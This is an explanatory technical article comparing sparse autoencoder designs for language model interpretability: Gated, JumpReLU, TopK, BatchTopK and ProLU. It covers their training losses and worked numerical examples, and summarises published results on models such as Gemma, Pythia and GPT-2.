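This example uses the earlier input $(11, -2, 3, 1)$, its three latents A, B and C, and a fourth latent D with decoder direction (0, 0, 0, 1). The true strengths are 5, 10, 3 and 1. λ is 4, the decoder bias and magnitude biases are zero, and training has produced the gate biases and scale factors below. B's encoder weights are 1.25 times as long as its decoder direction, so its reading is 12.5.

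| Latent | Reading | Gate bias | Gate value | Scale factor | Magnitude | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 12.5 | −4.5 | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gate for D is closed, so D's magnitude of 1 has no effect. The other three latents keep their full strengths, and the squared error of 1 comes from the last entry of the input. With the same λ, the best activations for an L1 SAE would be 3, 8, 1 and 0. The same latents would fire, but the squared error would be 13.

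### Training the gate

Adding a penalty on the gate's output to the reconstruction error would not train a Gated SAE's gate to detect when a latent should fire. The gate outputs 1 for an active latent and 0 for an inactive one, so the penalty would be exactly λ times L0. The derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would never adjust the gate's bias. The shared weights would still learn, but only from the magnitude path.

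Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead penalise the positive gate values themselves and add a third term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{aux}}\|_2^2$$

- The main reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ uses the SAE's actual activations. Its error trains the magnitude path and the decoder.
- The L1 penalty applies only to positive gate values, and pushes gates to close.
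- The auxiliary reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{aux}}$ uses the positive gate values as if they were activations. Its error pushes gates to open when their latents would help.

In the example, the main error is 1 and the penalty is 4 × (3 + 8 + 1) = 48. The auxiliary reconstruction, which uses 3, 8 and 1, has an error of 13, so the total loss is 1 + 48 + 13 = 62.

Without the auxiliary term, the loss could only push a gate's bias down. The SAE could also use a version of the scale loophole. It could halve the shared weights and the gate bias, which would halve the penalty without changing which gates are open, and then double the magnitude path's scale factor to compensate. The auxiliary term prevents this by requiring the gate values to be large enough to reconstruct the input.

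The last two terms together are the ordinary L1 loss applied to the gate values, so the gate values shrink exactly as an L1 SAE's activations do. With one latent and a feature of strength $g$, the best gate value is $g - \lambda/2$, and the gate opens when $g$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. The magnitude path can then output $g$ itself. In this simple case, a Gated SAE does what statisticians do when they select predictors with the lasso and then refit them without the penalty.

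The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error can change the gate but not the decoder directions, which are trained only on the main reconstruction error. If the copy were not frozen, the shrunken gate values would also influence those directions, as shrunken activations do in an L1 SAE.

### Equivalence to a JumpReLU encoder

Because the paths share their weights, one encoder with a different activation function can replace both. Let $z$ be the magnitude path's value before the ReLU. The gate is open when

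$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) > -b_i^{\text{gate}}$$

Multiplying both sides by $e^{r_i}$ and adding $b_i^{\text{mag}}$ turns the left side into $z$:

$$z > \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = b_i^{\text{mag}} - e^{r_i}\, b_i^{\text{gate}}$$

The latent therefore outputs $z$ if $z$ exceeds the threshold $\theta_i$, and zero otherwise. This activation function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from zero to $\theta_i$ at the threshold. If the threshold is zero or negative, the function is an ordinary ReLU. In the example, the thresholds are 2 for A, C and D and 3.6 for B. B's magnitude of 10 passes unchanged, and D's magnitude of 1 becomes zero.

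In the earlier toy example, lowering a ReLU's bias by 1 removed most false positives but halved a correct activation of 2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the same false positives without changing the activation of 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer this as another reason, besides the L1 penalty's direct effect, why Gated SAEs might reconstruct better.

The equivalence applies only to what the trained SAE computes. The Gated loss still trains the threshold indirectly, through an L1 penalty and an auxiliary reconstruction.

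### Fidelity with half as many latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on the neuron activations of GELU-1L and on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual streams of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They covered five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B, and trained SAEs with several values of λ at each site.

Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation than one of an L1 SAE with the same number of latents, because the decoder runs twice. To make the comparison fair, "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" uses L1 SAEs with 50% more latents. The table pairs SAEs from the paper that recovered almost the same share of the language model's loss. The L1 SAEs have 196,608 latents and the Gated SAEs have 131,072.

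| Site | Loss recovered, L1 | Loss recovered, Gated | L0, L1 | L0, Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output, layer 4 | 90.96% | 90.94% | 62.1 | 24.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | 78.44% | 78.41% | 79.8 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-7B, attention output, layer 20 | 85.95% | 85.85% | 32.6 | 14.8 |
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 97.15% | 97.14% | 27.8 | 12.3 |

In each pair, the Gated SAE uses fewer than half as many active latents as the other SAE. Despite the high percentages in the last row, both SAEs seriously damage Gemma-7B's performance, raising its loss from 2.54 to 3.03.

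Gated SAEs also gave a better trade-off on GELU-1L and at every site in Pythia-2.8B. On Gemma-7B they did better at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites. The results for the attention output of layer 27 are hard to interpret, because replacing the original activations with reconstructions improved the model's predictions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. On their text, even replacing every activation with the average activation lowered the loss.

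Some of the largest gaps between L1 and Gated SAEs reflect failed training more than gating. On the residual stream of Gemma-7B's layer 6, an L1 SAE recovered 97.9% of the loss with 25.4 active latents, while a Gated SAE recovered 97.8% with only 4.3. But only 39% of the L1 SAE's latents were still in use. Every SAE in the table above had at least 88% of its latents in use, so failed training is a much less likely explanation for the differences there.

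L0 may also be slightly unfair to L1 SAEs, because it counts their many barely active latents the same as strongly active ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing those weak activations after training might close some of the gap. In their rescale-and-shift test on GELU-1L, removing shrinkage alone closed little of the gap.

### Which parts of the design matter

Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and retrained the SAEs on GELU-1L's neuron activations.

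Unfreezing the decoder in the auxiliary term reduced fidelity. Fixing every scale factor at 1, so that the paths could differ only in their biases, reduced it slightly. The scale factors therefore help, but most of the gated autoencoder's benefit doesn't depend on them.

Giving each path its own encoder weights also made the results slightly worse, which is more surprising because separate weights can represent everything shared weights can and more. The best direction for detecting a feature could differ from the best direction for measuring its strength, for instance if another feature often interferes with the measurement. On GELU-1L, any such advantage was too small to outweigh the difficulty of training the extra parameters. GELU-1L has only one layer, so the result may not hold for larger models.

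These experiments did not test removing the auxiliary term entirely from the Gated SAE. A later study of a related design removed it, and nearly all of the latents stopped firing.

### Anthropic's replication

In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic trained Gated, TopK and ordinary L1 SAEs and compared their squared error at different levels of L0. The Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally well, and both did much better than the L1 SAEs. Differences in tuning are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the team had spent more effort tuning the L1 SAEs and had not given the TopK SAEs OpenAI's method for preventing dead latents (those that almost never fire). Anthropic presented the results as preliminary, but they are useful evidence because a separate team obtained them with its own training method.

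The replication required unfreezing the decoder in the loss's auxiliary term. Anthropic let the lengths of the decoder directions vary during training instead of fixing them at one. With the decoder frozen, the directions kept getting shorter and the magnitude path's scale factors kept growing. Unfreezing the decoder solved this. A likely explanation is that Anthropic's penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction, so shortening the direction lowers the penalty. The magnitude path can make up for the lost length in the main reconstruction. The auxiliary reconstruction gets worse, but a frozen decoder receives no gradient from it, so nothing pushes the length back up.

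*Jumping Ahead* also combined the length-weighted penalty with an unfrozen decoder, on Gemma 2 9B. The trade-off between L0 and fidelity was similar to that of the original Gated loss, and the SAEs no longer needed resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. With the original loss, about 40% of the latents at layer 20 were dead even with resampling. Freezing the decoder seems to matter less than the GELU-1L experiment suggested, at least when the decoder's directions can change length. But *Jumping Ahead* changed the penalty and the freezing together, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

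However, better reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, including Gated ones, on eight measures. They found that improvements in standard measures, such as reconstruction at a given L0, did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

### Remaining costs and bias

The 50% increase in computation applies only to training steps. Total training time usually rises by less, because researchers spend much of it running the language model to produce activations or reading saved activations from disk. A trained Gated SAE doesn't need the auxiliary reconstruction, so running it takes about as much computation as running an L1 SAE of the same size.

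The L1 penalty still affects which latents fire. A larger λ makes the gate open only for stronger features, and the magnitude path cannot restore a feature whose gate stays closed. When latents overlap, the gate can also open for a latent whose feature is absent, as happened with the L1 penalty in the earlier three-latent example. Refitting corrected that mistake because it solves for each input separately, but a magnitude path uses the same weights and bias for every input.

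The L1 penalty can also affect the magnitude path through the shared weights, because it acts on $\mathbf{w}_i$ through the gate and the magnitude path uses the same encoder direction. The scale factor and separate bias can correct the size of an activation, but they cannot change that direction. The γ values close to 1 show that the activations are about the right size overall, but not whether the latents and encoder directions are the best ones. *Jumping Ahead* reports that, on Gemma 2 9B, SAEs that use the same activation function but penalise L0 directly reconstructed more faithfully than Gated SAEs at the same L0. The L1-trained gate may be part of the reason.

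Penalizing the gate also doesn't reproduce every effect of penalizing the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs from different random starting points on eight language models. They looked at the 50 latents whose removal hurt each model's predictions most. Depending on the model, an average of 95% to 100% of these latents had a close match in another training run for L1 SAEs, compared with 11% to 99% for Gated SAEs.

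### Gates that open in both directions

A Gated SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent opposites that lie along one line, such as pressure being too high or too low. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a version in which one latent can represent both. Its gate opens when the gate value is above an upper threshold, giving a positive activation, or below a lower one, giving a negative activation. The sparsity penalty grows in proportion to how far the gate value lies beyond either threshold, much like an L1 penalty, but the thresholds are not subtracted from the activation. As in the original Gated SAE, an auxiliary reconstruction with a frozen decoder trains the gate.

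Sign-aware SAEs were tested at three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 active latents, those with 16,384 latents explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more variance than Gated SAEs with 32,768. Their share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower. This gap was smaller at every site when the Gated SAEs also had 16,384 latents, and it reversed at one, so some of the reduction came from the smaller dictionary.

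On Pythia-1B's MLP output, removing the auxiliary term left 98% of the latents dead and lowered the share of loss recovered to 27%. This is the most direct evidence that a gate needs its own reconstruction task, although it comes from the two-sided design.

In a blinded test, a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides of a latent. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that the signed latents mainly save capacity, and may often combine features that aren't recognisable opposites. The version with 32,768 latents reconstructed very badly in some runs on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream. Starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents during training prevented these failures.

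## JumpReLU and TopK: limiting how many latents fire

Gated SAEs still need an L1 penalty on the gate during training, but JumpReLU and TopK SAEs do not. Both designs limit how many latents fire and train the strength of each active latent only to reduce reconstruction error. The JumpReLU loss adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, while a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents on every input.

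### A fixed cost for each active latent

Take one latent whose decoder direction has length one, and a feature of strength $g$. With an L0 penalty, the loss for an activation $a$ is

$$(g-a)^2 + \lambda\,[a>0]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the latent is active and 0 if not. An active latent adds λ to the loss whether its activation is 0.1 or 10, so its best activation is $g$, which leaves a loss of λ. Switching the latent off leaves a loss of $g^2$. The latent should therefore stay at its full value, $g$, if $g^2$ exceeds λ, and switch off otherwise.

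The cutoff is $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for an L0 penalty and λ/2 for an L1 penalty. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 and an L0 penalty with λ = 0.25 both have a cutoff of 0.5, but they treat the features above it differently:

| True strength | Activation, L1 | Activation, L0 | Squared error, L1 | Squared error, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

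Suppose researchers raise the cutoff to 1 to make an SAE sparser. With an L1 penalty, the coefficient must rise to 2, which lowers every surviving activation by 1 instead of 0.5. With an L0 penalty, the coefficient must rise to 1, and the surviving activations don't change.

Overlap between latents doesn't bring the shrinkage back. For any fixed set of active latents, the L0 penalty is constant, so the best activations are the least-squares ones. Rescaling can't lower an L0 penalty either, because halving an activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the number of active latents the same. *Jumping Ahead*, which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, fixed the directions at length one anyway, but the team later found that freeing them did not change the trade-off between L0 and fidelity.

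The drawback is that the activation jumps at the cutoff. A feature of strength 0.49 gets an activation of 0, while one of strength 0.51 gets 0.51. Fan and Li designed their penalty to avoid this discontinuity, which also prevents gradient descent from minimising L0 in the ordinary way.

### Training a threshold without a gradient

A JumpReLU SAE computes the same function as a trained Gated SAE, with a threshold $\theta_i$ on each latent's encoder value $z_i$. It learns the thresholds directly, from a simpler loss:

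$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,L_0$$

The L0 term gives the encoder and decoder no gradient, so only the reconstruction error trains them. Sparsity depends on the thresholds, which have no ordinary gradient either. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.4 and its encoder value on some input is 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.41 changes neither the activation nor the number of active latents, and the same is true if the value is 0.2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero on every input except one whose value is exactly 0.4, where the loss jumps.

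The average loss over all possible inputs still changes smoothly. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.41 switches the latent off on every input with a value in between. Each of those inputs saves λ, and its reconstruction error changes by some amount, usually for the worse. *Jumping Ahead* derives the resulting slope:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

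Here $\Delta_i$ is the increase in squared error from switching latent $i$ off, averaged over inputs at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of encoder values there. If few inputs fall near the threshold, moving it has little effect.

For a single latent that reads its feature perfectly, $\Delta_i$ is $\theta_i^2$, so the slope is zero when $\theta_i = \sqrt{\lambda}$. With λ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.4, the slope has the same sign as 0.16 − 0.25, which is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold. At 0.6 the slope is positive, so the threshold falls. The threshold settles at 0.5, the cutoff in the table above.

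Interference changes the threshold. Suppose that on a quarter of the inputs near the threshold, the feature is absent and the encoder is responding to other features, which their own latents already reconstruct. Switching the latent off on these inputs lowers the error by $\theta^2$ instead of raising it. The average of $\Delta$ is then $0.75\,\theta^2 - 0.25\,\theta^2 = 0.5\,\theta^2$, so the threshold settles at about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

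### Estimating the slope from a batch

A batch of training data will almost never contain an input exactly at the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* therefore uses the inputs that fall within a narrow window of width ε around it. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the estimate of the slope is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|z_i-\theta_i|<\varepsilon/2}\big(2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \lambda\big)$$

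The number of inputs in the window divided by $N\varepsilon$ estimates the density, and the dot product with the reconstruction error estimates $\Delta_i$. If no other latents fire, the dot product term is zero on inputs just above the threshold, because the latent has reconstructed its feature. The term is about $2\theta^2$ just below the threshold, so the average over both sides is about $\theta^2$.

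Suppose the threshold is 0.4, λ is 0.25, and 200 of 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over a window of width 0.1 centered on the threshold. The 100 inputs above the threshold contribute 0 and the 100 below contribute 0.30 on average, so the average over all 200 is 0.15. The density estimate is 200/(10,000 × 0.1) = 0.2, and the estimated slope is 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.25) = −0.02. The exact slope is 0.2 × (0.16 − 0.25) = −0.018, so the estimate is too low by 0.002. A window of width 0.01 would make this bias ten times smaller, but it would contain only about 20 inputs, so the estimate would vary more from batch to batch.

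After rescaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1, the team found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers, with batches of 4,096 inputs. The window above is a rectangular kernel, which weights every input inside it equally. Kernels that give more weight to inputs near the centre produced similar results.

The forward pass uses the real threshold, and the backward pass replaces the missing derivative with a substitute, called a straight-through estimator, that is nonzero only inside the window. Such substitutes are often heuristic, but this one produces an estimate of the gradient of the average loss, which does exist. Training needs only one pass through the decoder and no auxiliary reconstruction, unlike training a Gated SAE.

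Researchers can't tell in advance which λ will give the L0 they want. *Jumping Ahead* also tested a penalty that grows with the distance from a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with this penalty finished close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those with the plain L0 penalty.

### JumpReLU, Gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B

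The main test in *Jumping Ahead* compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. The team trained them on 8 billion tokens, at the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of layers 9, 20 and 31, with several sparsity levels for each design. The team then measured how much the reconstructions raised the language model's loss.

At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the loss less than Gated SAEs did, and they matched or often slightly outperformed TopK SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had few dead latents without resampling, but both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did.

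The gain in fidelity did not seem to reduce interpretability. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each latent came from, and their ratings were similar for all three designs. In an automated test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The predictions were slightly more accurate for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but accuracy varied much more among latents of the same design than between designs.

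The team described JumpReLU as a mild improvement. The published comparison covers one language model, though preliminary results on the Pythia models were very similar. These results and Anthropic's replication suggest that the choice among the three designs matters much less than no longer penalising the activations themselves.

### ProLU, a parallel attempt

Taggart (2024), in *ProLU: A Nonlinearity for Sparse Autoencoders*, had proposed nearly the same activation function a few months earlier. A ProLU latent outputs its encoder value $m$ if both $m$ and $m + b$ are positive, and zero otherwise. When the bias $b$ is negative, this is a JumpReLU with a threshold of $-b$. Taggart made the change because an ordinary encoder bias shifts every activation by the same amount, so a latent's activation can match its feature's strength at only one strength.

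The bias $b$ has no gradient, for the same reason that a JumpReLU threshold has none. Taggart tried two substitute gradients. One treats the bias as if it belonged to an ordinary ReLU, so its gradient is 1 whenever the latent is active. The other is a straight-through estimator that sets the bias gradient to $m$. Both use every active input, however far above the threshold, while the estimate in *Jumping Ahead* uses only inputs near it. Neither of Taggart's gradients matches the slope of the average loss.

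ProLU SAEs also kept the L1 penalty, so the pressure to shrink activations remained. Even so, they reached a better trade-off than ordinary L1 SAEs and SAEs that penalise the square roots of activations. Taggart was unsure why. The activations might be less suppressed, as a plot of L1 against L0 suggested, or the invented gradients might happen to point towards a lower L0.

In later tests on OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that ProLU SAEs reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same L0. Every SAE trained with the straight-through version of ProLU had an L0 below 25, even with a weak penalty. *Jumping Ahead* left ProLU out of its comparison because of such results. Performance apparently depends on how researchers train the threshold, not only on having one.

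### Keeping the k largest latents

TopK SAEs avoid both the penalty and the learned threshold. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* took the idea from work on image data by Makhzani and Frey in 2013. For each input, a TopK SAE works like this:

1. Compute the encoder's value for every latent.
2. Keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input from the latents that remain.

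The main training loss of a TopK SAE is just the squared reconstruction error. In the earlier example with latents A, B, C and D, the true strengths are 5, 10, 3 and 1. If the encoder computes them correctly, an SAE with $k = 3$ keeps 5, 10 and 3 at full strength, and the squared error is 1. With $k = 2$ it keeps 5 and 10, and the squared error is 10.

Weakening an active latent lowers this loss only if it improves the reconstruction. The refitting tests confirmed that the activations of TopK SAEs have almost no average bias. Researchers can also set L0 directly instead of training several SAEs with different penalties to get the L0 they want.

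### Reviving dead latents

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent outside the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient on that input. A latent that never reaches the top $k$ receives no gradient at all and stays dead. OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures.

One countermeasure is to start each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder direction. The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK:

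1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not fired in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the main reconstruction's error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and use them to reconstruct $\mathbf{e}$.
4. Multiply the squared error of that second reconstruction by a small number, typically 1/32, and add it to the loss.

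Dead latents thus learn to represent what the active ones miss, until some of them become useful enough to enter the top $k$. The extra step adds about 10% to training compute. With both countermeasures, only 7% of latents were dead in OpenAI's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations from GPT-4.

### How well TopK reconstructs

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared the designs mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had lower squared error than L1 SAEs at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, the advantage of TopK over L1 SAEs widened as the number of latents grew.

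TopK SAEs did even better on the language model's own loss. With 131,072 latents, they worsened GPT-2's predictions less than any other design at the same L0, including Gated SAEs. They still worsened predictions less when OpenAI compared SAEs with equal squared error, so their errors seem to fall on parts of the activation vector that affect the predictions less.

TopK also removed weak activations that did not fit a latent's apparent meaning. OpenAI automatically explained latents using simple sets of short token patterns. The share of true activations that these patterns predicted was over 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for L1 SAEs with a similar L0, while the share of predicted activations that were correct was only slightly lower.

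The reconstructions were still far from perfect. The 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but the resulting loss was that expected of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### The cost of a fixed k

A TopK SAE uses exactly $k$ latents for every input, so a token that carries little information gets latents it doesn't need, and a token with many features loses some that matter. OpenAI recognised this and suggested limiting the average L0 instead.

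A TopK SAE also adapts to the value of $k$ it was trained with. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested this by changing $k$ after training. A small increase in $k$ lowered the squared error a little, but raising $k$ well above the training value increased the error substantially. The language model's predictions degraded less than the squared error did.

The earlier example with the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) shows how extra latents can increase reconstruction error. Suppose the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, and an input contains only the first feature, at strength 2. The encoder's values are 2 and 1.2, because the directions overlap. With $k = 1$, the SAE keeps only the first latent and reconstructs the input perfectly. With $k = 2$, it adds the second latent at 1.2, which creates a squared error of 1.44. During training with $k = 1$, this false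 value has no effect on the loss for this input, so the loss doesn't push it toward zero.

OpenAI prevented the problem by training with two values of $k$ at once. Adding one eighth of the loss at $4k$ to the loss at $k$ was enough to keep the reconstruction improving as researchers included more latents in it, though it slightly raised the error at $k$ itself. L1 SAEs don't have this problem, because their encoders must push an unwanted latent's value to zero or below to keep it off.

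### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes the average number of active latents per input instead of the exact number. For a batch of $n$ inputs, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across the batch. An input with many strong features can use more than $k$ latents, and a simple input can use fewer.

The table shows a batch of two inputs with $k = 2$, and an encoder that reads every strength correctly.

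| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Kept by TopK | 5, 4 | 6, 0.5 |
| Kept by BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 6 |

Both SAEs use four latents in total. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, the total squared error is 9.14 for TopK but only 0.39 for BatchTopK, because BatchTopK drops a feature of strength 0.5 to keep one of strength 3.

BatchTopK is also closer to an L0 penalty than TopK is. In the earlier example with strengths 5, 10, 3 and 1, any penalty per active latent between 1 and 9 would select the same three latents as TopK with $k = 3$. On another input, the penalty that selects three latents would be different. In general, according to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK corresponds to a penalty per active latent that is set separately for each input, while BatchTopK corresponds to one penalty shared by the whole batch.

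During training, whether a latent fires on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. If the finished SAE worked this way, the same sentence could activate different latents in different batches. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest positive activation that survives in each of many batches and average these values to get a single threshold. In the example, the batch would contribute a value of 3. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE in which every latent has the same threshold.

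| Design | Cutoff in the finished SAE | What researchers set |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent | λ, or a target for the average L0 |
| TopK | A different cutoff for each input | The number of latents per input |
| BatchTopK | One threshold for all latents and inputs | The average number of latents |

The shared threshold in a BatchTopK SAE is less flexible than the separate thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE. If the encoder picks up more interference for one latent than for another, a JumpReLU SAE can raise only that latent's threshold. A BatchTopK SAE would have to lower the latent's encoder bias or change its weights, which could make its correct activations too low again.

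### BatchTopK compared with TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues trained all three designs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16, 32 or 64 latents active on average. BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better than TopK SAEs on both models and generally did less damage to the language model's predictions. The number of active latents in BatchTopK SAEs ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

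The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had lower squared error, but it disturbed the language model less than JumpReLU did only when about 16 latents were active. These SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens, compared with 8 billion in *Jumping Ahead*. JumpReLU's thresholds learn only from inputs inside a narrow window and may need the longer training, so we can't tell from these results which design is better.

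BatchTopK is more convenient to tune than JumpReLU. Bussmann and colleagues could set its L0 by choosing $k$, but for JumpReLU they had to search for penalties that gave roughly the right L0. *Jumping Ahead* describes a penalty that targets a chosen L0, which removes much of this difference.

### What limiting the count doesn't fix

Hard thresholding keeps features above the cutoff at full strength but still drops those below it. In the earlier example with perpendicular features of strengths 5 and 0.4, an L0 penalty with λ = 0.25 gives activations of 5 and 0, and so does a TopK SAE with $k = 1$. This is no better than refitting the L1 activations. Many weak features together can make up a large part of an activation vector. For example, a hundred perpendicular features of strength 0.4 have a total squared length of 16, and this L0 penalty would drop them all.

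A limit on L0 can also distort the decoder directions. Suppose an SAE may use only one latent per input. Some inputs contain feature 1 at strength 2, and half of those also contain a perpendicular feature 2 at strength 1. If the latent for feature 1 points exactly along feature 1, the average squared error across all inputs with feature 1 is 0.5. Tilting the latent's direction about 15 degrees towards feature 2 reduces the error to 0.23, but the latent then represents a mixture of the two features.

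Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated data from five features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature was more likely to occur alongside each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features all picked up a component of the first feature. When the first feature was less likely to occur with the others, that component was negative.

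A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. When L0 is too low, the wrong directions therefore give a lower reconstruction error than the true ones, and the two researchers also proved that the correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. They reached the same conclusions with JumpReLU SAEs.

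This weakens the comparisons between designs, because nearly all of them judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0. If that L0 is too low, the design with the lower error may just be better at mixing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Their evidence from a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, is less direct than their evidence from synthetic data, because nobody knows the model's true features. They used the decoder directions to estimate the right L0 for that model, and SAEs with an L0 near the estimate were also the best at identifying known concepts from a few latents.

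Like shrinkage, this problem arises because a constraint that researchers added to get sparse activations also changes what the SAE learns to represent. It differs from shrinkage in that these SAEs don't penalize the size of their activations.

### Which designs researchers use now

The large public collections of SAEs have moved away from L1. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released the first big JumpReLU collection, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model.

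McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the approach to all layers of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their SAEs have between about 16,000 and one million latents. The training loss replaces the plain L0 penalty with a quadratic one around a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(L_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

The targets range from 10 to 150 active latents. McDougall and colleagues kept the window width of 0.001 from *Jumping Ahead* and added a second penalty on latents that fire very often. This penalty uses the same straight-through estimator, because a latent's firing frequency is its average contribution to L0.

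*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for each layer of several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, a third-party summary, reports that these SAEs keep the top 50 or 100 latents.

Individuals have released smaller collections for newer models, also split between TopK and JumpReLU. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has a TopK SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, with $k = 50$ and OpenAI's usual settings for the auxiliary loss. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* uses JumpReLU, with an automatic controller in place of manual tuning for each layer.

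Researchers who train SAEs for a particular study often choose TopK or BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects latents across each batch during training and switches to a fixed threshold afterwards. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, a study of a reasoning model, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose TopK to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. They lowered $k$ from 200 to 20 early in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments suggest that lowering $k$ is safer than raising it, since SAEs that started with too high an L0 still learned the right features once it came down to the correct value, while SAEs that started too low never fully recovered.

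L1 penalties are still in use. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs among the widely used baselines. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses TopK but describes L1 as the other common method.

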